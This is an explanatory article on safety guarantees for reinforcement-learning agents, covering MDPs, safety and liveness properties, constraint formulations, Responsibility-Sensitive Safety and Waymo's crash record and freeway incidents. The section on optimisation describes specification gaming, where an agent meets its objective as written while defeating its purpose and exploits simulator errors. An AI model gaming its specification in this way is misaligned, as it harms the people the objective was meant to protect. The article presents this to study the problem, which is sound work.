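# Safety guarantees for learned agents: what they claim, how they are given, and why they are hard to make precise

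## What a safety guarantee for a learned agent says

A safety guarantee for a learned agent is a claim that the agent's behaviour will stay within stated bounds, under stated assumptions and with a stated strength. The agent may be a warehouse robot, a drone or a program that manages part of a power grid. It is called learned because its rule for choosing actions comes from training rather than being written by a programmer. The guarantees draw on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains such agents, and formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs and circuits correct.

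In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, observes what follows and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Its policy, now usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it has observed. Researchers model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) writes an MDP as a tuple (S, A, η₀, T), where S is a set of states, A is a set of actions, η₀ gives the probability of each starting state, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A trajectory is one run of the agent in its environment, written as a sequence of states and actions. The tutorial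 *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) explains that the MDP and the policy together determine the probability of every set of trajectories. Probabilistic guarantees are statements about these probabilities.

Suppose a robot carries boxes from a loading dock to a shelf. The short route crosses an aisle where people work, and the probability of a collision is 0.01 per trip. The long route goes around the aisle and lowers that probability to 0.0001. An MDP for this task needs three states (dock, delivered, collided) and two actions at the dock, one for each route. A policy either picks one route or assigns a probability to each. If the robot chooses by tossing a fair coin, it collides with probability 0.00505 per trip.

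Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the learner, here the robot, knows the possible states and actions but must discover the transition probabilities by trying actions. This is one reason why the method offers no safety guarantee by itself, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains. An agent that must try actions to learn their consequences will try some bad ones. Penalties for unsafe actions help, but even a fully trained agent may choose one.

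### The slots of a guarantee

A complete safety guarantee specifies six things: a system, a class of environments, a property the system satisfies in every environment of that class, the time horizon over which it does so, the probability that it does so, and the evidence for the claim. The first three come from formal methods. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes a verification tool as taking a model of the system, a model of the environment and a property, and returning yes or no, typically with a counterexample when the answer is no. The horizon, probability and evidence matter once the system behaves randomly and its designers know it partly through samples.

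"The robot avoids collisions with probability at least 0.9999" sounds complete. Here are two ways to complete it.

| Slot | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| System | one trained policy, frozen, which takes the long route | any policy at all, with an automatic brake between it and the wheels |
| Environments | the MDP above | any floor plan, if people walk at 2 metres per second or less |
| Property | no collision | no collision |
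| Horizon | one trip | 10,000 trips |
| Probability | at least 0.9999 | at least 0.9999 |
| Evidence | calculation from the MDP | proof from the brake's stopping distance and failure rate |

The long route satisfies claim A exactly. But over 10,000 trips, the robot collides at least once with probability 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.63. To meet claim B, it would need a collision probability of roughly one in a hundred million per trip. Könighofer and colleagues note that an event with a small chance of happening at every moment will eventually happen with probability one, so they often work with a finite horizon, such as the length of a mission or the expected life of a battery.

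Claim B is far more demanding, but it depends on an assumption that fails if anyone runs. A failure of Claim A is harder to notice. If the night shift starts stacking pallets along the long route, the figure of 0.0001 will be out of date, and nothing in the calculation will show it.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) put this dependence into a formula in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of research on cars, robots and other computer-controlled machines. An abstract guarantee is true of a model and the data behind it, while an operational guarantee is true of a physical system in its surroundings. The first implies the second only if the assumptions that tie the model to the world hold. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers. Of the labels they gave to assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, which for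 the robot includes whether it sees the person in the aisle. Assumptions about neural networks were rare, even when the machine contained one. Many safety guarantees also held only from certain starting states, a restriction that readers could easily miss.

*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) specifies a set of starting states, a number of steps K, and a probability of (1 − ε)^K that the system reaches a target region without becoming unsafe on the way. If ε is 0.0001 and K is 100, that probability is about 0.99. The system cannot leave the target region once inside, so the result extends to unlimited time. A separate constant, δ, sets the confidence that this conclusion, drawn from finitely many samples, is correct. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct" and describes results that have both an error tolerance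 and a confidence level. A probability of 0.99 is the chance that a run of the system reaches the target safely, while a confidence of 0.99 is the chance that the collected samples yield a valid guarantee. News reports of a "99% guarantee" seldom make clear which one they mean.

### What learning changes

In the classical successes of verification, the system was a C program or a circuit description, and most of the modelling effort went into reducing it to a manageable size. The robot's policy, by contrast, was learned rather than written. Seshia and colleagues point out that a deep network is hard to model even after training has stopped, and that training may well continue as new data arrive, so a proof about one version of the network need not apply to the next. The environment is even harder to model. For a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables.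 The traditional remedy is a model that permits more behaviours than can really occur. This keeps the proof valid, but here it would produce so many false alarms that the verification would be useless. Statistical methods face a related difficulty. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) stresses that the states an agent meets in use may be distributed differently from those it met in training, and that it will hardly have visited some states at all.

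Learning also makes "this system" ambiguous. In the simplest reading, it means one trained policy. Engineers freeze the network and then test it or prove something about it, and their result applies only until the next update.

A stronger claim covers every policy that an algorithm may output. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) gives such a guarantee for agents that must adapt to a new task without becoming unsafe on the old one. Engineers first mark a pair of state and action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. The method then computes a box around the trained network's parameters such that every network in the box ranks a safe action highest in any state where an unsafe one exists. After each training step it clips the parameters back into the box, so the guarantee holds whichever learning algorithm produces the updates. In small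 grid worlds, such as a frozen lake with holes in the ice, the guarantee held throughout adaptation, whereas safe behaviour decayed under a standard method that only discourages large parameter changes. The guarantee covers only the old task and assumes that the agent always takes its top-ranked action. It also requires that a wholly safe action exist. The warehouse robot has none, because each route carries some chance of collision and the engineers would have to mark both as unsafe.

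PAC results about learning algorithms give a weaker guarantee of this kind, that with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm will output a policy within ε of the best one. A warehouse that buys one robot gets the policy from one training run, and the owner cannot tell from the theorem whether that particular policy is within ε of the best one.

A guarantee about the finished policy does not cover its training. A robot that settles on the long route after 500 trial trips along the short one will have had, on average, five collisions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) addresses this with a filter that replaces the policy's dangerous actions before the agent takes them. The filtered trajectories stay within a safe set for all time, however unsafe the policies that the learning algorithm produces, provided that every training episode starts in that set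 and the filter is perfect. Anisimov and colleagues point out that this guarantee applies only to the policy and filter together, and that the filter may hide the fact that the policy has lost the ability to behave safely on its own.

### Safety and liveness

The technical meaning of "safety" in the property slot goes back to *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977). Lamport divided proofs about programs that run several processes at once into two kinds, according to the property being proved. A safety property states that something will not happen, for example that a process never puts a message into a full buffer. A liveness property states that something must happen, for example that the program finishes.

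Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave safety and liveness their standard formal treatment in *Defining Liveness*. A property P is a set of infinite sequences of states. P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a sequence in P. Researchers now call such a beginning a bad prefix, as in *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026). For "the robot never collides", the log up to and including the impact is a bad prefix, because nothing later can undo the collision. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence has at least one continuation in P. "The robot recharges at some point" is a liveness property, because no finite log rules it out. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

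Temporal logic provides a compact notation for properties of trajectories. "Always φ" is true of a trajectory if φ holds at every step, and "Eventually φ" is true if φ holds at at least one step. Jothimurugan and colleagues also use a warehouse robot as their example, and write its task as *Eventually g ∧ Always ¬o*, which means that the robot is at the goal at some point and is never at an obstacle. The operators can be nested, so "Always (order → Eventually delivered)" requires the robot to eventually deliver every order.

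A robot that never leaves the dock satisfies "Always not collided". *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) reports similar behavior in experiments where agents had to cross a grid containing bombs. On many runs the agent avoided every bomb but ran out of time before reaching the goal, so it reached the goal safely much less often than it avoided the bombs.

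Deadlines count as safety properties, which a newcomer would not expect. Könighofer and colleagues classify "the drone must reach the target within 30 minutes" as one, and the software newsletter Computer Things does the same for a response within 100 milliseconds. Both fit the definition, since if the drone has not arrived by minute thirty-one, the log is a bad prefix. The formal term therefore covers matters that endanger nobody, such as first-come-first-served, which is among Alpern and Schneider's examples. Everyday "safety" is broader in a more important way, because people mean by it the absence of harm, including harm that nobody thought to write down as a property.

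### Specifications and reward functions

A specification formally states which trajectories, or which probability distributions over trajectories, are acceptable. A reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action. Designers can use either to express what they want from an agent, but an agent built to satisfy the specification can behave differently from one built to maximize the reward.

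Suppose a delivery earns 10 points, each minute subtracts 1, and a collision subtracts c and prevents the delivery. The short route takes 2 minutes and the long route 5. The short route is then worth 7.9 − 0.01c on average and the long route 4.999 − 0.0001c, so they tie when c is about 293. With a penalty of 200 the robot cuts through the aisle, and with a penalty of 300 it goes round, though the designer may not have thought of the penalty as a trade-off between collisions and time. Under the specification "Eventually delivered and Always not collided", the long route is better however many minutes it takes, because it meets the specification with probability 0.9999, compared with 0.99 for the short route.

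Designers can also combine the two. Goodall and Belardinelli maximise reward subject to a safety probability of at least 1 − ε. With the penalty at 200 and ε at 0.001 per trip, the best policy still takes the short route about one time in eleven, because the limit allows it.

A standard reward function depends only on the current state and action, so it cannot express some tasks. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the example of going to a place and coming back, where the right reward at a point along the way depends on whether the agent is outbound or returning. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) therefore assigns the reward to the whole trajectory. This always works over a finite horizon. The designer gives a reward of 1 at the end if the trajectory satisfied the specification and 0 otherwise, so the policy with the highest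 expected reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the specification.

The translation can fail over an infinite horizon. Learning algorithms normally discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t for some γ below 1. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe an agent with two actions. The first reaches the goal at once with probability one half and otherwise never reaches it. The second leads to a waiting state from which the agent moves to the goal with a small probability ε at each step, so it eventually arrives with probability one. Under the specification "eventually goal", waiting is the better choice. But if the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the goal and γ is 0.99, their formulas give the first action a higher value whenever ε is below about 0.0101. The agent then learns to prefer an action that fails half the time to one that is certain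 to succeed eventually. A designer who knew ε could prevent this by choosing a γ close enough to 1. In reinforcement learning the designer usually does not know ε, and for some specifications no discounted reward function is correct for every possible value of ε.

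## Guarantees about a specification and guarantees about outcomes

Suppose the designers of the warehouse robot avoid these traps, and training gives them a policy that satisfies "Always not collided" with probability 0.9999 per trip. The robot may still do harm without colliding with anything, for example by parking across a fire door or startling someone on a ladder. The guarantee covers only the events that the specification mentions, in the model used for the proof, while a guarantee about outcomes would have to cover what happens to people.

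### What a guarantee can be about

The narrowest guarantees concern only a policy's inputs and outputs. An example is "whenever the distance sensor reads less than three metres, the policy outputs 'brake'". Engineers can check this claim without knowing anything about the warehouse. It remains true even if dust covers the sensor and makes it read ten metres regardless of what is in front of the robot.

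A broader guarantee concerns trajectories inside a world model, a mathematical description of the environment such as the robot's MDP. The guarantee "Starting at the dock, the robot reaches the state 'collided' with probability at most 0.0001" needs such a model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the move to this kind of guarantee as a step from input-output relations to input-outcome relations. One of its examples is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, so nobody can tell by inspecting the text.

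Even then, the "outcome" is a state in a model, such as "collided", rather than an injury to a person. To describe harm, Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, apply older terms from safety engineering to learned agents. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and an accident is the harm that follows when the hazard isn't controlled well enough. For example, high-pressure gas in a canister is a hazard that can lead to an accident, the violent rupture of the canister, and a thicker wall or a release valve makes that less likely. On this account safety belongs to a system together with its environment, so the same policy can be safe in one warehouse and dangerous in another. Bragg and Habli also point out that an incorrect decision need not be unsafe, as when a robot brakes for a shadow and hurts nobody.

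Some things people want to forbid are hard to write as a set of bad states. *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques* (Ashton, 2020) compares the constraints that researchers usually impose on learning agents with the laws those agents would have to obey. The usual constraint forbids a state, so a drone that must not be over a volcano violates its constraint whether it flew there or the wind blew it there. Many laws instead forbid causing a state. The UK's financial regulator prohibits trading algorithms from creating or contributing to disorderly markets, but markets can also become disorderly for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. To write that rule as a specification, the designer needs a causal model of the market as well as a description of disorder.

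### Where the chain can break

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the software-testing library Hypothesis, orders these levels from properties (things that should always or never be true) to a specification (which describes what the system does), to an implementation (which does it), and finally to reality, which is what people care about. Hatfield-Dodds considers the gap between each level and the next a substantial difficulty for every kind of formal method.

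The link from property to specification fails when the formal statement does not capture the intention. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives an example from an attempt to define which driver is responsible for an accident. The definition began with the common-sense rule that if one car hits another from behind, the driver behind is responsible. But if two cars are climbing a hill slowly and the one in front rolls back into the other, the driver behind is responsible under this rule, even though the driver in front caused the collision. A proof that some car never causes an accident under this definition could be valid without revealing the mistake, because finding it requires someone to think of a case like this one.

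Arithmetic often causes a gap between specification and implementation. Neural networks run on floating-point numbers, which a computer rounds at every step, while proofs are easier to write about real numbers. Hatfield-Dodds warns that conclusions about the real-number version may be irrelevant to the program that runs. Engineers can close this gap for small hand-written controllers. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) first proved that a general model of driving that permits many choices of speed never leads to a collision. They then proved that a particular controller is a refinement of that model, meaning that the model can reach every state the controller can, so the proof also covers the controller. A verified compiler turned the result into Python code. Training a neural network does not derive it from a proven model in this way.

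Strauss and Mitsch say that their proof does not settle whether the model represents real driving. They address this question with a monitor that checks, while the car drives, whether the model allows the change from one measured state to the next. While the check succeeds, the proof also covers the new state. If the car ahead brakes harder than the model permits, the check fails and the engineers learn that the proof no longer applies, though possibly too late to prevent a crash. The check also relies on an assumption about the world, namely that the measurements are accurate. Hatfield-Dodds doubts on similar grounds that a world model solves the problem of safety rather than moving it. This objection is strongest against plans to verify general-purpose AI.

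### A bound with three terms

A short calculation shows how much each failure matters. Let A be the event that the model's assumptions hold during a run, S the event that the trajectory satisfies the specification, and H the event that somebody comes to harm. Every run falls into exactly one of three cases: the assumptions fail, or they hold and the agent violates the specification, or they hold and the agent satisfies it. The probability of harm is therefore

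P(H) = P(not A and H) + P(A and not S and H) + P(A and S and H).

Dropping "and H" from the first two terms can only make them larger, which gives

P(H) ≤ P(not A) + P(A and not S) + P(A and S and H).

The terms on the right are model failure, violation and residual harm. If their values are 0.01, 0.000001 and 0.02, the bound is 0.030001. Verification limits only the violation term, by proving that the agent violates the specification at most once in a million runs when the assumptions hold. Reducing that term to zero would lower the bound only to 0.03, while halving residual harm would lower it to 0.020001.

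Every case of residual harm is a case of harm, so P(H) is also at least 0.02. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise a proof of "one violation in a million runs" for a machine that hurts somebody in at least one run out of fifty. The other two terms may overstate the danger, since a failed assumption or a violated specification often causes no harm, as when the robot brakes for a shadow. In this example, the probability of harm is between 0.02 and 0.030001.

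The numbers also come from different sources. Engineers calculate the violation figure from the model. The model-failure figure is the probability that the model is wrong, so it has to come from field data or somebody's judgement instead. Model failures also may not be independent from trip to trip. If the night shift stacks pallets in the aisle, the assumption fails for every robot on every trip that night. A 1% chance of that is very different from a 1% chance on each trip, even though both enter the bound as 0.01. For residual harm, engineers must search for hazards that the specification omits, and there is no clear point at which to stop searching.

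The probability of model failure also grows with the number of steps, as Dalrymple and colleagues show in a footnote. If a proof establishes that a policy satisfies its specification for n steps, relative to a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the policy will satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1000, this lower bound is only 0.37, even though the proof itself may be certain. Keeping the bound at 0.99 over 1000 steps would require an ε of about 0.00001. At ε = 0.001, the allowance for model failure reaches the 0.01 in the example above after about ten steps.

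Dalrymple and colleagues offer this as a simple example of how a guarantee can take doubts about the world model into account. It does so, but the formula requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step given that there has been no error so far, a condition the footnote leaves implicit. Suppose instead that the model makes exactly one error in every run, equally likely at any of the 1000 steps. The chance of an error at any particular step is still 0.001, but the chance of a run without errors is zero. If engineers know only the overall chance of an error at each step, the best lower limit they can give is 1 − nε, which in this case is zero. Even when the condition holds, 0.37 is only a lower limit, because the robot can still deliver its box after some errors, such as misjudging the speed of a forklift three aisles away.

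### Why optimisation widens the gap

Residual harm depends on the policy as well as the specification, and training selects the policy. Suppose 100 policies satisfy "the robot never touches a person". Ninety-eight keep their distance and have a 0.0001 probability of injury per run. The other two pass people at full speed with a few centimetres to spare, so people jump aside and fall, and the probability of injury is 0.02. If the designers picked one of the 100 policies at random, the average probability of injury would be about 0.0005. But the two close-passing policies also deliver boxes faster, so a learning algorithm that maximises reward among the policies that satisfy the specification will select one of them. Residual harm is then 0.02, forty times higher than with a random pick, although the specification and the proof are the same.

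Harm is hard to define, so designers specify something they can measure instead, such as contact with a person. This substitute may track harm well in ordinary situations but stop tracking it once an agent optimises against it. Researchers call the resulting behaviour specification gaming, in which the agent meets its objective as written but defeats the purpose. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". Dalrymple and colleagues apply the law to specifications and conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to remain reliable, especially for systems that are good at optimising or planning.

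Optimisation can increase model failure too, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue about driving simulators. Suppose a simulator predicts the real accident rate of one driving policy to within one in a billion. Engineers then replace that policy with a new one that, with a probability of one in a hundred million, makes a strange manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and leads to an accident. The simulator may not reproduce that confusion, because the old policy never caused it, so its accuracy for the old policy does not guarantee its accuracy for the new one. Training in a simulator tries out many policies, and those that benefit from the simulator's errors will score well there. Ashton describes the result as misspecification, in which the agent optimises for an environment that does not faithfully reproduce the one it will work in, and then performs poorly.

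Waymo's driverless taxis provide a partial example. On 18 May 2026, seven of them in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), that the software had been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A car that enters a work zone to avoid a hazard it ranks higher is following its priorities, but not achieving the safety they were meant to provide. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update that ranked construction zones more appropriately against other hazards, recognised them better, and slowed the car when it might be in one.

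This is a weaker example of specification gaming than the textbook cases. It is unclear from the filing whether the priorities came from training or from a programmer, and how many of the cars failed to recognise the zone. Recognition failures and wrong priorities also belong in different terms of the bound, because a failure to recognise cones breaks an assumption about perception, whereas a wrong order of priorities can cause residual harm even if perception is perfect.

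### Two claims about driverless cars

Driverless cars let us compare a proof about rules with a record of outcomes. The rules are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at Mobileye. RSS aims to guarantee that a car will never cause an accident. This guarantee rests on an interpretation of the legal duty of care, and it is an example of Ashton's rules about causing a state. It does not cover accidents that others cause, because no car could prevent all of them. A car surrounded by others in the middle lane of a busy highway can do nothing to ensure that none of them hits it, and it can avoid such situations only by staying off the road.

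The simplest part of RSS concerns a car that follows another along a single lane. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars and ρ the rear car's response time. The model assumes that the rear car accelerates by at most a_acc during the response time and then brakes by at least b_min, and that the front car never brakes harder than b_max. The minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

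or zero if this comes out negative. The first three terms give the farthest that the rear car can travel before it stops, and the last gives the shortest distance in which the front car can stop. Take two cars at 30 metres per second, a response time of half a second, an a_acc of 2 metres per second squared, a b_min of 4 and a b_max of 8. The safe distance is then about 79 metres.

The proof works by induction over time. The rear car starts at a safe distance. If the gap becomes unsafe, the car must respond within ρ seconds and then brake at a rate of at least b_min until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula allows for the worst that can happen during this manoeuvre, so the cars cannot collide while it lasts. A stopped car may not move off until the gap is safe, and once it is, the argument starts again. Strauss and Mitsch verified this with the theorem prover KeYmaera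 X. The key to their proof is that, at every moment, the rear car would stop behind the front one if both braked.

Within its assumptions, this result rules out more than any amount of test driving could. It has no time limit, and it applies however engineers produced the driving policy, as long as the car obeys the rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also show that if all road users meet the assumptions and respond properly, there will be no accidents. But if the front car in the example brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the rear car needs a gap of about 90 metres and has only 79, so in the worst case it hits the car in front. The engineers could assume a larger b_max, but the car would then have to leave longer gaps. With no limit on b_max, it would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues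 therefore want regulators to set such parameters. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023), which extends RSS to junctions, describes RSS as splitting the safety theorem into a conditional lemma, which researchers prove, and an assumption, which may be false and so make the proof less useful.

Waymo's claim is about outcomes. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, Fortune, 2026) reports the company's figure of 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Waymo's published data give rates of 0.67 such crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, which amounts to 841 fewer crashes. The count includes every injury crash, whoever was at fault. In the terms of the bound, it estimates P(H) directly for one kind of harm, without separating model failure,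 violation and residual harm. It includes injuries whether or not anyone listed their causes in advance, and it covers accidents that RSS deliberately leaves out. Front-to-rear crashes show a smaller reduction than the other types for which Waymo gives a percentage, 48% compared with 96% for crashes at intersections. The data do not show which vehicle hit the other, but a car can do little to prevent others from running into it.

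An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. The size of the reduction depends heavily on what one counts. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the institute found reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, whereas in Waymo's injury data San Francisco has the largest reduction of the three, at 90%. Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is the same as its overall rate, but its human benchmark is far higher there than in the other two cities. Both studies leave little doubt that the cars crashed less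 often than people did, but neither supports applying a single percentage to a new city.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on freeways and called its freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to Sataua, three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 six days earlier, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had done the same in May, before the recall and the software update meant to prevent such incidents.

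The ban is consistent with the crash record. Waymo said that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have added to a count of injury crashes. In Bragg and Habli's terms, the regulator acted on a hazard, while the record counts accidents. The record also ends in June, and its comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, because Waymo had driven too few miles on freeways. It pools all versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the software and vehicles make definitive conclusions difficult. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues go further, arguing that the count of miles must start again after a change to a single line of planning code. Waymo replies that pooling versions is common practice in research on vehicle safety, and that it evaluates each new release separately before deployment.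 Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people might also drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they are used to them, in which case a good record would no longer predict future safety.

So the record makes it very unlikely that Waymo's cars, on the streets and in the period it covers, were in injury crashes as often as human drivers were. It does not rule out a dangerous fault in the next release, or one that has not yet injured anybody, and Waymo considers the mileage too small to judge fatal crashes separately. RSS would not have ruled out the freeway incidents either. None of the five common-sense rules behind it mentions a closed lane, and a car can keep a safe distance from every other vehicle while it drives into a construction site. California will lift its restrictions once Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles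 and other road hazards, which a lower crash rate on city streets would not show.

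## Safe on average, safe with high probability, always safe

Waymo's crash record is an average over many millions of miles, whereas California's regulator acted on individual incidents involving a handful of cars. Safety is similarly ambiguous in reinforcement learning. Researchers often assign a numerical cost to each undesirable state or action, separate from the reward, and look for the policy that earns the most reward while some measure of cost stays below a limit. An MDP with such a limit is called a constrained MDP. Whether the agent "satisfies its safety constraint" depends on the measure, and a policy that satisfies the constraint under one measure can badly violate it under another.

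*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common constraints, which the table below reduces to six. A run has steps h = 0 to H, and the cost at step h is c_h, which lies between 0 and 1. U is the set of unsafe states, E is an average over runs, and P is a probability over runs. The factor γ^h discounts later costs. The last column ignores discounting and applies each constraint to a robot that sometimes stands in front of a fire door. Each step is one minute, and the cost is the fraction of the doorway the robot blocks.

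| Constraint | Formula | For the robot at the fire door |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | E[Σ γ^h c_h] ≤ d | The blocked fractions add up to at most d on an average shift |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | E[Σ γ^h 1(s_h ∈ U)] ≤ d | The robot spends at most d minutes at the door on an average shift |
| Joint chance constraint | P(s_h ∈ U for some h) ≤ ε | The probability that the robot stands at the door at all during a shift is at most ε |
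| Expected cost at each step | E[c_h] ≤ d_h for every h | At each minute, the blocked fraction averaged over shifts is at most d_h |
| Almost-sure cumulative cost | P(Σ γ^h c_h ≤ d) = 1 | The blocked fractions add up to at most d on every shift |
| Almost-sure cost at each step | P(c_h ≤ d_h) = 1 for every h | The blocked fraction is at most d_h at every minute of every shift |

"Almost surely" means with probability one. The survey splits the last row in two, depending on whether the limit stays the same throughout the run. A varying limit is useful, for example, for a car on a road where the speed limit changes. About half of the algorithms in the survey use the first row, expected cost. It has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so methods for maximising reward carry over to it easily.

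### Which constraints imply which

Wachi and colleagues say that one constraint can be transformed into another if, for any limits on the first, the second can be given limits that allow exactly the same policies. One constraint conservatively approximates another if every policy that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. A constraint on expected visits to unsafe states can be transformed into one on expected cumulative cost by setting the cost to 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. An almost-sure limit on cumulative cost conservatively approximates the same limit on expected cumulative cost, because the average cannot exceed the limit if no run does.

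The survey also turns cumulative constraints into constraints on each step by tracking the remaining budget, which without discounting is d minus the costs so far. The total stays within d exactly when no step costs more than what remains. The same argument works for expected costs if one compares the expected cost at each step with the expected remaining budget.

However, a designer cannot fix these step limits in advance. Suppose the budget is 1 over two steps, and the designer wants to allow a cost of 1 at either step but not at both. Fixed limits that allow a cost of 1 at either step also allow it at both. The limit must therefore depend on the run so far in the almost-sure case, and on the policy itself in the expected case.

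The link between expected visits and the joint chance constraint has a short proof. Let N be the number of steps that a run spends in unsafe states, without discounting. Let I be 1 if the run ever enters an unsafe state and 0 if it does not. If I is 0, then N is 0, and if I is 1, then N is at least 1. So I ≤ N in every run, and averaging over runs gives

P(the run ever enters an unsafe state) = E[I] ≤ E[N].

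Limiting the expected number of visits to unsafe states to 0.01 therefore limits the probability of ever being unsafe to 0.01. This is useful because the joint chance constraint is hard to optimise directly, so most researchers replace it with something easier.

The converse fails because an agent that enters an unsafe state may stay there. If each step is one minute and the robot blocks the fire door on 1% of shifts, for 200 minutes each time, the probability of entering an unsafe state is 0.01 but the expected number of unsafe steps is 2. In general, E[N] equals the probability of entering an unsafe state multiplied by the average number of unsafe steps in the runs that do. The probability and E[N] are equal when the unsafe event ends the run, as a collision does for the warehouse robot. The inequality also gives no useful bound on the probability once the limit on E[N] reaches 1. For example,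 a robot that is allowed to block the door for an average of five minutes per shift could block it on every shift.

A limit on the probability of being unsafe at each step allows a higher probability over a whole run, because small risks accumulate, as they did over the warehouse robot's 10,000 trips. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, define safety as staying in the safe set throughout the run, and note that this is stricter than being safe with high probability at each step separately. They prove that a limit on the average probability per step guarantees safety over the whole run if the designer divides the allowed probability by the number of steps. To keep the probability of blocking the fire door below 1% over a 480-minute shift, the limit must be about 0.00002 per minute.

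### An agent that can only go left or right

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the difference between average and almost-sure limits is easy to calculate. An agent has two actions. "Left" earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage and returns the agent to the same state. "Right" ends the run.

Suppose the limit on expected damage is 5. An agent that goes left with probability p each time goes left p/(1 − p) times on average, so its best choice is p = 5/6. It then earns 5 and does 5 units of damage on average. Damage exceeds 5 whenever the first six moves are all left, which happens in (5/6)^6, or about 33%, of runs. It reaches 20 in (5/6)^20, or about 2.6%, of runs. One run in six ends immediately and earns nothing.

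With an almost-sure limit of 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. It earns exactly 5 and does exactly 5 units of damage in every run. Its averages match those of the random policy, so the two are equally good under the expected limit, and a learning algorithm that uses only that limit could return either.

The counting policy needs memory. The agent is in the same state after one left as after five, so a policy that looks only at the state must go left with the same probability each time. Any probability above zero gives some chance of six lefts in a row, so the only memoryless policy that meets the almost-sure limit goes right at once and earns nothing. Castellano and colleagues solve this by adding the remaining damage budget to the state, so that the policy can go left while some budget remains.

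*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea with costs of any size. It argues that landing a plane safely with probability 0.99 may not be good enough, and that a car that stays in its lane "on average" could cause a catastrophe. In theory, the method gives the agent an infinite penalty once it has used up the budget, but in practice the penalty is large and finite, so training only approximates the almost-sure constraint.

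An almost-sure constraint can also be too strict. Both of the warehouse robot's routes carry some risk of collision, so no policy that delivers boxes satisfies "almost surely no collision". The constraint also doesn't favour the safer route. Castellano and colleagues calculate the budget each action needs from which transitions are possible, regardless of their probability, so a collision probability of 0.0001 counts the same as one of 0.01. A joint chance constraint is more useful for this robot because it distinguishes between the routes and can be met. Almost-sure constraints work best where the model rules out some events entirely, which is hard to establish from samples alone.

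### Who and what the average covers

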